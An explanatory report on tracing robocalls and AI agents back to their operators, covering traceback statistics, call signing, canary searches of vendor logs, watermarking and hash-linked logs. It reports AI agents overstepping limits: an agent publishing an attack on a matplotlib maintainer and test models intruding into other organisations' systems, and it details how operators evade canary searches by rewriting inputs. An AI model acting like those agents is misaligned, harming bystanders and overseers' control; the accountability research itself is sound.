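RGTN and TheSwissXperts presumably answered the group's queries, since the traces got past them. So a company can answer traceback queries and still keep accepting harmful traffic. Under its procedures, the group can still label a provider non-cooperative if it answers but takes no reasonable steps to stop originating illegal calls.

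The traceback results were ready a month after the complaint, but the FCC's letter to RGTN is dated 24 August, more than eleven weeks after that. The letter acknowledges that similar robocalls were still being placed in the meantime.

### What the group's figures cover

The Industry Traceback Group reported these figures to the FCC in May 2025:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of suspected illegal robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 |
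| Traces of targeted live scam calls | 607 | 1,408 |
| Providers identified | 699 | 714 |
| Providers identified for the first time | 270 | 275 |
| Providers that ignored three or more requests | 94 | 77 |
| Average hops per trace | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Completed robocall traces in which the caller was warned or cut off | 84% | 69% |

More than 800 of the 5,014 traces in 2024 began with a referral from law enforcement. Another 800 calls led to suspected SIM boxes, but the group was looking for those, so the number is weak evidence of how common they are.

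The 69% is a share of completed traces, and the filing doesn't give the number completed, so readers can't use it to work out how often a trace leads to action. It also combines warnings with disconnections. A warning may have no effect on the caller, and a disconnected caller can sign up with another provider. Rupy cites a figure of nearly 70% for 2022, so the drop from 84% may only mean that 2023 was an unusual year.

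The shorter average route also has more than one possible explanation. Callers may be using more direct routes, which are easier to trace. But if the average includes unfinished traces, it could also have fallen because traces are stopping earlier.

The group filed its information on 2025 with the FCC on 1 May 2026. Rupy cites that filing on how call signatures help tracing but doesn't repeat any annual totals. Trace numbers in FCC documents roughly indicate volume. The FCC's *Final Determination Order and Removal Order* (2026) against the provider SK Teleco lists trace number 22774 for a call from 31 January 2025, and the RGTN letter lists number 35115 for a call from 5 January 2026. If the portal numbers traces in order, the group opened about 12,000 traces in eleven months, more than twice its total for 2024.

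That is only an estimate, because the group sometimes traces a call months after it took place, and some numbers may belong to requests that it leaves out of its annual totals. However, it is consistent with the group's 2026 workshop page, which lists roughly 40,000 traces since the start.

Outsiders now have less data for checking the group's work. The FCC used to publish quarterly reports on traced calls but stopped after 2024. In a filing quoted by Commsrisk, Walker says the agency stopped because the reports showed how often it failed to act. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. The FCC still sends Congress an annual list of the providers that took part in traces and those that refused.

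### How companies obstruct a trace

The simplest way for a provider to stop a trace is to ignore the request. In 2024, 77 providers ignored at least three requests, about one in nine of those identified that year. Since the portal opened, 459 of 2,158 providers, or about one in five, have ignored at least three. These counts miss any company that ignores one or two requests and then disappears, as we would expect a firm set up for a single scam to do.

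Walker found that certain companies account for a disproportionate share of unanswered traceback requests. Between April 2023 and December 2024, 49 providers each received more than five requests and reportedly failed to answer at least 85% of them.

It can be hard to tell obstruction from incompetence. SK Teleco left 16 requests unanswered between 31 March and 11 April 2025. When the FCC asked why, the company blamed a misconfigured spam filter and said it had finished its answers or was finishing them. The group never received any. The excuse may have been true, but it couldn't explain why SK Teleco still hadn't answered after the FCC sent it the list of requests. In June 2026, 14 months after the first missed request, the FCC ordered other carriers to stop taking SK Teleco's calls. According to the group's workshop page, this was the first shutdown to result from the 24-hour rule.

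Other companies reply that they can't find the call. The Industry Traceback Group saw more of these replies in 2024 and calls them an emerging tactic. A provider might honestly fail to find a call, for example because its records are incomplete. But if the downstream company has a record of receiving the call from that provider, one of the two must be wrong. The portal only collects their answers, so it can't determine which one on its own. The downstream company may have named an innocent firm to protect its real customer.

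Companies posing as legitimate phone providers exploit the same weakness. The group has found them repeatedly, sometimes using internet domains that resemble the real ones. They were especially common in traces of calls impersonating government agencies, utilities and banks. Because a downstream company supplies the contact details for a provider that is new to the portal, a query may go to the impostor. If it goes to the real company, that company will truthfully say it never carried the call. Bercu also describes networks of shell companies that use misleading credentials to sign up with US providers.

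When a downstream company names a firm that turns out to be an impostor or won't cooperate, the group holds the downstream company responsible. This seems sensible, because the downstream company chose to do business with the suspect firm and is usually in the best position to know who has been paying it. The policy also gives companies a reason to check firms before accepting their traffic. But it doesn't recover the missing part of the route, so the caller may still escape.

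Even a complete trace can end at a victim of the fraudster if the calls came from a hacked customer account. In about 7% of completed traces in 2024, providers reported that someone had compromised a customer's systems or account and used them to make the calls. The group describes these reports as claims, and a provider that doesn't want to lose a profitable customer has a reason to make one. If the claim is true, finding the intruder requires the customer's login records or other evidence from outside the phone network.

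When a traceback is blocked, investigators can sometimes trace a callback number instead. If the caller leaves a number for victims to ring, the group asks the company that serves it for the customer's name, contact details and payment information, a method the group calls "trace forward". Unlike the number on the victim's display, which a scammer can fake, a callback number has to work. If the customer is another reseller or a forwarding service, the group repeats the request there. The method has no explicit backing in law or regulation, and Bercu wants Congress to endorse it. It can't help with calls that leave no callback number.

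### Why long routes are fragile

A complete trace requires an answer from every company, so its chance of success falls as the route gets longer. If each of n hops independently produces a usable answer with probability p, the probability of completing the trace is pⁿ. The values of p below are illustrative, not measured. The first route length is the 2024 average, and the second is deliberately long.

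| Chance of an answer at each hop | 4.9 hops | 15 hops |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 21% |
| 95% | 78% | 46% |
| 99% | 95% | 86% |

If each company on a call's route answers 95% of traceback requests, more than one trace in five fails on a route of average length, and more than half fail on a 15-hop route. To complete 90% of traces over 15 hops, each company would have to answer about 99.3% of requests.

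Using the average route length makes the result slightly too pessimistic, because short routes raise the true figure more than long routes lower it. Assuming independence is a bigger problem. TransNexus' *Industry Traceback Group analyzes robocall tracebacks*, which covers an earlier report by the group, notes that longer routes take longer to trace, not only because there are more companies to ask. Companies near the source have the most to lose from an honest answer, so they may well be less reliable than the big consumer carriers at the receiving end.

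Suppose that four companies each answer 99% of the time and the fifth, nearest the caller, answers half the time. The average is about 89%. If every company answered at that rate, the formula would give a 56% success rate, but the actual rate would be 48%. Nearly all the failures would occur at the one company that could identify the caller.

Independence matters even more when investigators trace several calls from the same campaign. If each trace had a 78% chance of success and failures were independent, at least one of three traces would succeed 99% of the time. But three traces of calls on the same route are likely to meet the same uncooperative company. At Blue-Grace, the second and third traces got no further than the first for this reason. Repeating a trace helps with accidental failures, such as a missed email, but if a company has decided not to answer, investigators need a call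 that took a different route.

A failed trace can still be useful, because each answer identifies another company. Finding the gateway requires only the hops between the recipient and the gateway to work. If each company answers 95% of the time and the gateway is the third company asked, the chance of reaching it and getting an answer is about 86%, however long the route is beyond it.

### Automating the search

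Making call records searchable in advance is one way to avoid waiting for each company. *Jäger*, a 2024 computer security conference paper by Adei, Madathil and colleagues, proposes a design for automated traceback over encrypted call records. The design encrypts the records because a searchable collection of unencrypted ones would expose who calls whom and which carriers do business with one another.

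The main advantage of such a system is that investigators could continue a trace even if a company in the middle of the route didn't respond. Under the current procedure, they would not know which company to question next. If the next company had already deposited its record, they could find that record using the dialled number and the time of the call. Carriers would also have to submit records before they knew which calls anyone would investigate, so it would be harder to withhold only the incriminating ones.

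The difficulty would be getting providers to participate. Bercu says traces have involved roughly 2,000 providers from 75 countries. Those that now ignore queries would have little reason to deposit accurate records. Some governments may also object to a shared store, even an encrypted one. In its pitch to Southeast Asian countries, the group emphasises that traceback centralises nothing and that each country's records stay in that country.

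In the Blue-Grace case, automation would have helped only if GUGUcompany had received the calls from another provider and that provider had deposited its records. If the caller was GUGUcompany's own customer, no other phone company had a record of the account.

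## Tracing an agent's action back to its operator

Telephone traceback depends on four conditions: every carrier can recognise the call from the same few details, keeps a record of it, and has a duty to answer traceback requests, and the route ends at a company whose customer is the caller. Agents' actions meet these conditions only in part. Researchers have proposed several workarounds, and two sets of incidents from 2026 show what attribution is like without them.

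### How an agent's path differs from a call's

An agent's task changes form as it moves, so a company that has the operator's original instruction may not be able to find it by searching for the words of the harmful message.

Timing is also less reliable for tracing agents than for tracing calls. A call passes through every carrier within seconds, so carriers can search their records around a single moment. An agent can keep notes and set reminders, so it may read a message on Monday and act on it on Thursday. Investigators who searched only Thursday's records could miss the Monday session that led to the action.

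When a task is split among many agents, an investigator working backwards from one harmful message has to follow only one branch. Tracing is harder when several inputs feed into one action. A phone call has one upstream company at each hop, but an agent's action can draw on an operator's instruction, a web page and another agent's report at once. The investigator then has several branches to trace, and someone has to judge which input caused the harm. A missing handover record can also end a trace, just as a carrier that doesn't respond can.

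Phone companies have 24 hours to answer a traceback request. A court can order a model vendor to disclose records, but Chocron and colleagues point out that investigators must first name the vendor and roughly identify the session. A vendor can't find the session from a report that "some agent" harassed a customer.

The customer who ran the agent is also harder to trace. An agent's internet address leads at best to a hosting company, and its email or social media accounts are disposable. The account at the model vendor is more useful, but it may belong to an intermediary such as Vapi, which lets its customers build phone agents on models from several vendors. Investigators then have to ask the intermediary which of its own customers ran the agent.

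### Searching a vendor's logs for planted text

The protocol that Chocron and colleagues published in May 2026 traces an agent to its operator's account without following the chain. An investigator plants distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The agent passes what it reads to its model, so the canary appears in the model vendor's logs under the operator's account.

The protocol involves the operator, the agent, the vendor, the victim and an authority, meaning a body with permission to investigate on the victim's behalf. It has four steps:

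1. The authority places a canary in content that the agent is likely to read.
2. It notes when the agent read the content, and sends the canary and a short time window to each participating vendor.
3. Each vendor searches the inputs of every session that was active in that window.
4. The search produces a ranked list of matching sessions. The vendor can warn or suspend the account holder itself, or pass the result to the authority.

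The window surrounds the moment when the agent read the canary, so an agent that waits days before acting doesn't defeat the search.

If the agent is talking to someone, as in a romance scam, the authority can put the canary in a reply. Otherwise, the authority has to predict where the agent will go next. This is easy if the agent tries each server on a network in turn, and harder if it picks victims by type. The authority plants canaries along the expected route, with alarms that record when something reads them. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the canary and the search finds nothing. Unrelated agents could also read a canary on a public web page, so a match there would need further checking.

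The simplest canary is an exact string, such as a random identifier or an invented case number. This works if the operator means no harm and doesn't filter what the agent reads. A malicious operator can install software that rewrites all incoming text before the vendor receives it, which destroys exact strings. For these operators, Chocron and colleagues use semantic canaries, properties that can survive rewording, such as a caller's mood, a habit of speech or the layout of a page.

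One such property can't identify a session, since many callers are angry. The authority therefore draws *k* properties at random from a list of *n*, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain at least *m* of them. The researchers assume that the operator knows the list, *k* and *m*, but not which properties the authority drew. They also assume that the operator can't see the authority's request or change the vendor's logs.

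To be certain of avoiding a match, the operator has to remove *n* − *m* + 1 of the *n* listed properties from everything the agent reads, where *m* is the number of planted properties the vendor needs to detect. If the list has 30 properties and the vendor needs three of the five planted ones, the operator has to remove 28. Removing a fixed half of the list would avoid a match half the time. If the authority plants nine properties and the vendor needs four, removing half works only about 21% of the time. These odds assume that the removal and the vendor's detection both work perfectly, and the experiments show that this is far from true.

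### How well the search worked

The researchers tested the protocol on 200,000 synthetic conversations, on pages from a public web archive, and on an agent attempting 15 purpose-built hacking puzzles in an isolated environment. Exact strings worked almost perfectly when nobody filtered the input. The search recovered every reference code planted in a conversation and every identifier planted in a puzzle server's responses. Web agents often strip or summarise pages before the model receives them, so canaries in visible text and file names did better than those in hidden parts of the page.

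The results for semantic canaries are more mixed. In each test in the table, the authority planted five properties, and the vendor needed three of them in conversations and four elsewhere. "Targeted rewriting" means the operator knew the list and tried to rewrite every property on it.

| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
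|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking sessions | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones. The researchers didn't correct for this, so some of the apparent accuracy may come from the extra text. The false-match rate for hacking was estimated from only 150 sessions.

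The 19.2% is a serious weakness, because fraud and harassment mostly happen in conversation. Planting more properties helps. With nine, targeted rewriting reduced recovery from 100% to 84.7%, while doubling the length of the messages and removing more than a quarter of the names and numbers. This supports the researchers' argument that an operator can't suppress canaries without spoiling the agent's work. But they didn't measure how much the rewriting damaged messages with five properties, where it mostly defeated the search.

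False matches may be a bigger obstacle in practice. If 10,000 other sessions were active in the search window, the vendor would wrongly match about 150 of them if they were conversations, or 1,060 if they were web sessions, at the rates in the table. A stricter setting, which planted nine properties and required six for a match, wrongly matched only 0.2% of conversations, but it found only 79% of the marked ones. It would still leave about 20 unrelated sessions on the list.

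The authority could repeat the process with a new set of properties and keep only the accounts that matched both times. If errors were independent, an innocent account would match twice about four times in a million, and the right account would do so about 62% of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, because one customer's sessions tend to resemble each other. An operator could also change accounts between the two attempts.

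An operator who knows everything except the secret draw can also discard any input that contains enough of the listed properties to be suspicious. At the strict setting, this would discard 84% of ordinary conversations. The researchers present that as a serious drawback, and it would be for many businesses, but a fraudster might accept it. The robocaller in Frankel's example made a profit when one call in 4,000 earned anything, and an operator who discards 84% of conversations needs only about six times as many contacts to compensate.

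Searching for exact strings appears to take little compute. In tests on up to 13,000 sessions, search time rose in proportion to the number of sessions, and searching tokens, the units of text that models process, was about twice as fast as searching characters. But a large vendor may have millions of sessions running at once, and the researchers haven't searched a real vendor's logs. The method also works only if the agent is still reading input and runs through a vendor, so it can't trace an operator who runs an open-weight model privately.

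### Tracing from the finished text

Sometimes only the agents' text is available, for example because someone pasted it into an email and the logs are confidential or gone. For such cases, *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Implicit Execution Tracing, a method for identifying which agent wrote which part.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and scores every candidate for the next token. Under this method, each agent has a secret key that shifts the scores slightly, in a pattern that also depends on the preceding tokens. Someone with the keys can later slide a window along the text and measure how well each agent's pattern fits. They then divide the text into passages at the points where the best-fitting agent changes, and assign each passage to an agent.

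Without such marks, the text contains few clues. When the researchers had ChatGPT attribute the text directly, it got about 31% of tokens right with four agents and 20% with six, compared with 25% and 17% for random guessing. The researchers report that their method stays accurate after someone removes the agents' names and scrambles the boundaries between their contributions.

A successful check for a mark shows which key was used on a passage, but connecting that key to an operator requires a separate register. The order of passages in a document may differ from the order in which the agents worked. Many harmful actions, such as deleting a file, leave no text to examine. Anyone who can check for a mark has the key needed to add one, so a dishonest keyholder could frame another agent.

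Malicious operators have no reason to mark their agents' text. A vendor could in principle mark output with a different key for each account, but it would have to test each suspicious text against millions of keys, whereas the experiments involved at most six agents. Chocron and colleagues add that many marks of this general kind don't survive when a second model rewords the text.

### Linking records so that changes show

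Another approach is to make agents' own logs hard to alter without detection. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) describes one design. It is an individual internet draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the internet's technical standards body and that has no official standing. This version was due to expire on 3 December 2026.

In Hood's design, an agent produces a signed record when it responds to a request. The record identifies the agent and what it did, and leads to the person or organisation accountable for it. A hash function turns the record into a short fingerprint, which changes completely if anyone alters even one character. Each record contains the fingerprint of the one before, so the fingerprint of record *i* is

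*hᵢ* = H(*rᵢ*, *hᵢ₋₁*)

where *rᵢ* is the record's own content and H is the hash function. If someone later edits record 2, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy stored in record 3.

Every agent keeps its own chain of records. When an action depends on something another agent did, the action's record includes that agent's identifier and the fingerprint of the relevant record. It can list several such records, so the design can represent forked paths. An investigator can start from the harmful action and work back through each agent's records, checking signatures and fingerprints.

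Linking records by fingerprint only reveals changes made after a record is written. An agent can still write a false record, or none. An operator who controls the signing key can also rewrite an earlier record, then recompute and re-sign everything after it. To catch that, someone else must have kept one of the original fingerprints. Hood's design sends fingerprints to the parties an agent deals with, so they could keep copies, but it doesn't publish them in a shared log. The draft also treats every broken link as evidence of forgery or omission, which seems too harsh, since a software crash could break one.

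The methods need different people to cooperate and prove different things:

| Method | What a successful result shows | Who has to cooperate | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone traceback | The companies that carried the call, back to the caller's provider | Every carrier on the route | One carrier that won't answer |
| Planted text | Which vendor account ran a session that read the text | The model vendor | Thorough rewriting, or a model run without a vendor |
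| Marked output | Which key marked each passage | Whoever runs the models, and whoever holds the keys | Unmarked agents, and possibly rewording |
| Hash-linked records | That a record hasn't changed since someone else received a later fingerprint | Every operator in the chain, and outsiders who keep fingerprints | False or missing entries |

Of the three agent methods, only planted text is designed to work against an operator who doesn't want to be found. The other two are more useful when several honest companies need to work out whose agent made a mistake.

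### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected code submitted by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published an attack on him that ran to about 1,100 words. Shambaugh described his search for the agent's operator in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on The Shamblog.

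The harm was public, so it was easy to notice. The only records Shambaugh could get were the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site where it submitted code. Using a method a reader sent him, he found that the agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that period. This was good evidence that software was doing the work, but it didn't show whose software it was.

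Shambaugh asked people who ran similar agents to check whether this one was theirs. The owner could prove control of the agent without giving a name by sending him a unique code and posting the same code from one of the agent's accounts.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In the account Shambaugh published on The Shamblog, the operator said they had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software, but had not ordered the attack or read it beforehand. They had switched between models from several vendors so that no single company could see everything the agent did. They also released the file that defined the agent's personality.

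The operator posted this account on the agent's blog, which suggests that they did control the agent. Their other statements are harder to check because nobody released any logs beyond the GitHub activity. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. The public still didn't know the operator's name, and the best account of what had happened came from the operator, who had the most reason to play down their role.

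This case looks well suited to a log search. The agent was easy to reach because it checked GitHub for replies and answered them. Planting a canary might not have been necessary, because Chocron and colleagues count any long passage of input as a canary if it is unique within the search window. Shambaugh's comment rejecting the code might have qualified.

Using several vendors would have meant more requests, but any vendor whose model processed the comment could have found it independently. Switching between vendors would have kept each one from seeing the agent's overall behaviour, but it would not have hidden the operator's account. The sessions might also have contained the operator's messages to the agent, which would have helped settle whether anyone ordered the attack.

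### When AI companies investigated their own models

Between July and September 2026, several AI companies disclosed that models they were testing had entered other organisations' systems. Hugging Face was the only victim known to have detected an intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had more than 17,000 logged events but couldn't tell which model was responsible, or even whether a vendor hosted that model.

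*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives OpenAI's side of the timeline. A security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on 19 July, its investigators linked the activity to Hugging Face's incident on 20 July, and the company told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. OpenAI made the link about a day after it began looking, whereas Hugging Face couldn't identify the operator even with detailed records. By then, OpenAI had hired outside security advisers to check its understanding of what the models had done (OpenAI, 2026).

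OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its test runs on 23 July and had found three intrusions by the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Telephone traceback and canary searches both begin when somebody reports a problem, so neither would have started here.

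Even a willing company can miss incidents in its own logs. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which included a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. It found no other cases as serious. The scan shows that a vendor can search a very large archive without a canary, provided that it knows what sort of event to look for.

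The records showed what had happened more clearly than why. In July Anthropic described the intrusions as mainly an operational failure, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. In September, interpreting largely the same transcripts, it said it had relied too much on those statements and concluded that the models had been reckless and their reasoning had been biased.

Other cases became public in different ways. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported one from its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta confirmed a case to Fortune (2026) and promised a full account, but The Information had already reported it from unnamed sources, according to Shepparton News. Google had known about its cases since July but disclosed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, writes Willison (2026), a software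 developer and commentator. Google's explanation was that its model had caused no harm and had stopped once it recognised that the systems were real.

The OpenAI and Anthropic cases offered close to ideal conditions for attribution, because the same company ran the agent and the model, held full transcripts, and had no customer to identify. The public still depended on each company to decide to investigate and then disclose what it found. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks. This is a better check than Anthropic's own word, but METR had that access through a contract that Anthropic chose to sign.

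### What to log and for how long

The cases suggest which records would be most useful:

- **What the model received, and when.** A canary search needs the input as the vendor got it, after any rewriting, linked to an account.
- **Every version of the agent's instructions.** Shambaugh wanted the history of MJ Rathbun's personality file, because the agent could edit the file and nobody could tell which lines the operator had written.
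- **Each handover.** Both sides should store the same identifier for the task, which would do the job that the dialled number and time do for a call.
- **Each outside action.** The tool, the account and the time allow an investigator to match the agent's log with the victim's.

Handover records can be small, like a carrier's record of a call, so companies could keep them longer than the full text of a session. If a canary search starts quickly, companies may need to keep the text for only a few days. Semantic searches can also use data from inside the model, which Chocron and colleagues suggest vendors keep only briefly.

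Keeping transcripts only briefly is a problem when harm is discovered late. Anthropic found its January intrusion in August, so it would have lost the relevant transcripts if it deleted everything after six months.

The European Union's AI Act also sets a six-month minimum. High-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically, and both the companies that provide them and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least that long. Regulators can request access to the logs. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them. Whether the duties bind anyone yet depends on that amendment.

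The Act would leave large gaps even when fully in force. "High-risk" covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that fixes bugs in public software would probably fall outside that category. The logging rules also don't give victims a way to have a vendor's logs searched, or require companies in a delegation chain to use a common identifier.

### Who may search, and the privacy objection

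Chocron and colleagues would accept search requests only from authorised parties, keep an auditable log of the requests, and have the vendor or a court review a match before anyone acts on it. A further safeguard could come from telephone traceback, where the Industry Traceback Group protects customers' identities more strictly than carriers' names. A model vendor could similarly confirm a match and warn or suspend the account, but withhold the customer's identity until it received a legal order.

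Tracing AI agents raises more serious privacy concerns than tracing phone calls, because a model vendor's logs may contain medical questions, unpublished writing and company secrets. A search that finds a harmful agent by the text it read can also be used to find people by what they read. For example, a government could plant a phrase in a dissident newsletter and ask which customers' AI assistants had summarised it. Keeping the logs for longer would also give hackers more to steal.

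Supporters can reply that the vendor runs the search itself, that the search covers a short period, and that the authority doesn't see any unrelated sessions. Ordinary operators don't have to register or reveal their identity in advance, whereas Hood's design sends an identifier for the accountable owner with every request. Vendors already keep logs linked to accounts and run automated safety checks on what their models process.

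These are good answers to the fear of bulk surveillance, but they don't help with the newsletter, where the government needs only a narrow search. The real protection there is to limit who may ask and for what. Vendors would struggle to enforce those limits alone, because they can't tell from a random identifier where somebody planted it. The authority would have to declare the location and the suspected harm, and an independent body would have to check those declarations afterwards.

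False matches are also a privacy problem. If a search returns 20 unrelated sessions alongside the right one, someone at the vendor may have to read all 21 to find it.

Vendors could reduce the intrusion by storing less. Adei and colleagues proposed encrypted call records for telephone traceback, and a vendor could similarly store fingerprints of short passages instead of the passages themselves. The vendor could then search for an exact string without keeping readable conversations. Fingerprints wouldn't work for semantic canaries, which require the text or data from inside the model, so vendors that stored only fingerprints would find careless operators but miss those who rewrite what their agents read.

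## What a carrier's signature on a call vouches for

Traceback begins only after someone complains, while call signing makes a carrier identify itself at the start of the call. Under STIR/SHAKEN, the carrier that puts a call onto the internet-based phone network attaches its name and a grade for how sure it is that the caller may use the displayed number. The name is hard to fake, but the grade is only the carrier's own claim, and some carriers have given the top grade to callers displaying someone else's number.

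### How a carrier signs a call

Suppose a dental clinic phones a patient:

1. The clinic's carrier creates a short token containing the clinic's number, the patient's number, the time and a grade of A, B or C.
2. The carrier signs the token with its private key, a secret that only it should hold. The signature depends on every character of the token, so nobody can change the clinic's number afterwards without making the signature invalid.
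3. The carrier adds the signed token to the message that sets up the call, along with the address of its certificate. The certificate names the carrier and contains a public key, which anyone can use to check the signature.
4. The carriers in the middle pass the token on.
5. The patient's carrier fetches the certificate, makes sure that an approved body issued it, and checks the signature. It can use the result when it decides whether to block the call or show the patient a warning.

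Every carrier that handles the token can read it, although the FCC describes the second step as encryption. The token includes the patient's number and the time so that a fraudster can't copy a valid token from one call to another.

An industry board, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), sets the rules for which carriers may sign calls. A company called iconectiv applies those rules and gives each approved carrier a credential, which the carrier must present to one of 11 certification authorities to get the certificates it needs to sign calls. Certificates expire, so a carrier that loses its credential should eventually be unable to sign.

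To qualify to sign calls, a carrier needs a revenue form on file with the FCC, an industry company code and an entry in the Robocall Mitigation Database. The FCC complains that these requirements don't establish whether the applicant is a legitimate business. STI-GA (2026) counted more than 1,900 approved carriers. More than 550 joined in 2025, most in the four months to September, after the FCC ruled that carriers must sign with their own certificates. A carrier may still pay another firm to sign, but it must choose the grade itself. The smallest carriers pay $450 for 2026.

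### What A, B and C mean

The grades, which the industry calls attestation levels, have these definitions:

- **A, or full attestation.** The carrier put the call onto the internet-based network, has a direct relationship with a customer it can identify, and has verified that the customer is associated with the number.
- **B, or partial attestation.** The carrier put the call onto the network and can identify the customer, but hasn't verified the customer's link to the number.
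- **C, or gateway attestation.** The carrier has no relationship with the caller, or can't meet the conditions for A or B.

If the clinic gets its number from the same carrier it places calls through, that carrier can give an A. If it gets the number from one company and places calls through another, the second company knows the clinic but didn't assign the number, so it should give a B unless it has further evidence.

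RGTN, the gateway for the scam calls to Blue-Grace's employees, had no dealings with the caller, so the correct grade was a C. The correct grade would have been the same if the caller had been a real Blue-Grace employee phoning from abroad, so a C doesn't mean the number is false.

The technical standard lets each carrier decide what counts as a customer's right to use a number. The "customer" may be a reseller, a firm that buys phone service in bulk and sells it on. In that case, the carrier knows the reseller but may know nothing about the person making the call.

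### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A valid signature with an A can seem to establish four things, but the cryptography proves only one of them.

| Claim | What supports it | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| This carrier signed the call | The signature check | Someone else is using the carrier's key, or the carrier got its credential under a false identity |
| The carrier knows its customer | The carrier's word, given with an A or B | The carrier never checked |
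| The customer may use this number | The carrier's word, given with an A | The carrier relied on the customer's promise |
| The call is honest | Nothing | A fraudster has rented a real number |

Even the first claim is narrow. TransNexus reports that in some traces run in 2025, the carrier that signed the call wasn't on the call's route.

The last row matters a lot if Walker is right that many illegal callers rent their numbers. SIM boxes cause a similar problem. The mobile carrier assigned each SIM card's number and knows which account holds the card, so it may give an A to a call that began overseas.

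### The New Hampshire robocalls

The best-known false A-level attestations were on the robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice in January 2024. Lingo Telecom signed 3,978 of the calls with an A, although voters' phones displayed the number of a prominent New Hampshire political operative who had nothing to do with the calls.

A terminating provider that checked those signatures would have found nothing wrong, because Lingo had signed the calls. But Lingo's claim about the number was false, and Lingo hadn't verified it. According to the FCC, Lingo had relied on its customer's general assurance that the customer was associated with the numbers it used.

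Investigators traced the calls to Lingo and then to that customer, Life Corporation, a Texas company that places bulk calls for clients. The client in this case was Steve Kramer, a political consultant who later admitted he was behind the calls. The signature could identify only Lingo, so investigators had to use ordinary methods to get from Lingo to Kramer.

Lingo settled with the FCC in August 2024 for $1 million, half the penalty the agency had proposed. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million that September. By 3 December it had referred his case to the Justice Department, as it does when someone fails to pay. The FCC told Congress that the government collected no fines in 2024 under the law that covers robocalls and spoofing.

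New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025. The verdict is consistent with the FCC's finding, because the FCC fined Kramer for displaying a misleading number, while the state had to prove different offences. Although both the carrier and the caller were identified, only the carrier is known to have paid anything.

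The FCC acted quickly on the AI voice, ruling unanimously in February 2024 that the existing limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices.

### How often the grade is wrong

Critics of call signing often quote the share of bad calls that carry an A. The credit bureau TransUnion cites a TransNexus figure, which the FCC repeats, that 89.4% of calls from the ten most prolific robocall originators had an A. Numeracle, a caller-identity company, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls did. These figures show that an A doesn't guarantee an honest call, but they don't measure how often carriers give false grades, because a robocaller who rents numbers can properly get an A on every call.

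Samples of calls with false numbers are better evidence. The American Bankers Association reported on 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half of the calls had an A or a B. Any A in that sample was wrong, but a B could be correct because a carrier that gives a B doesn't vouch for the number.

Transaction Network Services (TNS), a call-analytics firm, looked at calls from invalid numbers, which no customer can have a right to use. In the first half of 2025, some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of these calls, and carriers outside the top tier gave an A to 57%. This is the strongest evidence of careless or dishonest grading, because a carrier that checked the number at all would have seen that it was invalid.

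The Industry Traceback Group's 2025 figures, summarised by TransNexus, suggest that false A grades are less common among traced calls. The originating provider had signed the call in 65% of traces. About 75 traces involved a spoofed number with an A grade. In about 1,000 traces, a downstream carrier had added an A or a B, although only the originating provider may give those grades. Some of those carriers may have been wholesalers properly signing for a reseller that the group counted as the originating provider.

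TransNexus doesn't give the total number of traces. If the total was between the Industry Traceback Group's figure for 2024 and the estimate of roughly 12,000 for 2025, the 75 cases would be about 1% of traces, and the 1,000 would be between 8% and 20%. If the group recognised most of the spoofed numbers, a false A on a spoofed number plays a small part in the illegal calls it traces, and rented numbers and unsigned calls would be bigger problems.

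More recent data also suggest that carriers with many robocalls don't grade more generously than average. According to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, the ten signers with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed that month, about the same as the share across all calls with a reported grade.

### Where signatures get lost

The token travels in a type of message that only internet-based calls use. Older phone networks can't carry it, so one older link anywhere on the route removes the signature. A carrier further along can sign the call again, but it can give only a C, and the new signature identifies that carrier instead of the originating provider. In the US, only the first intermediate carrier on the route currently has to sign a call that arrives unsigned.

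The gap is mostly among smaller carriers, which have been slower to replace older equipment. TNS (2026) found signatures on 85% of calls between the seven largest US carriers in 2025, but on 17.5% of calls between smaller ones. By mid-2026 TNS put the rate for carriers outside the top seven at around 20%.

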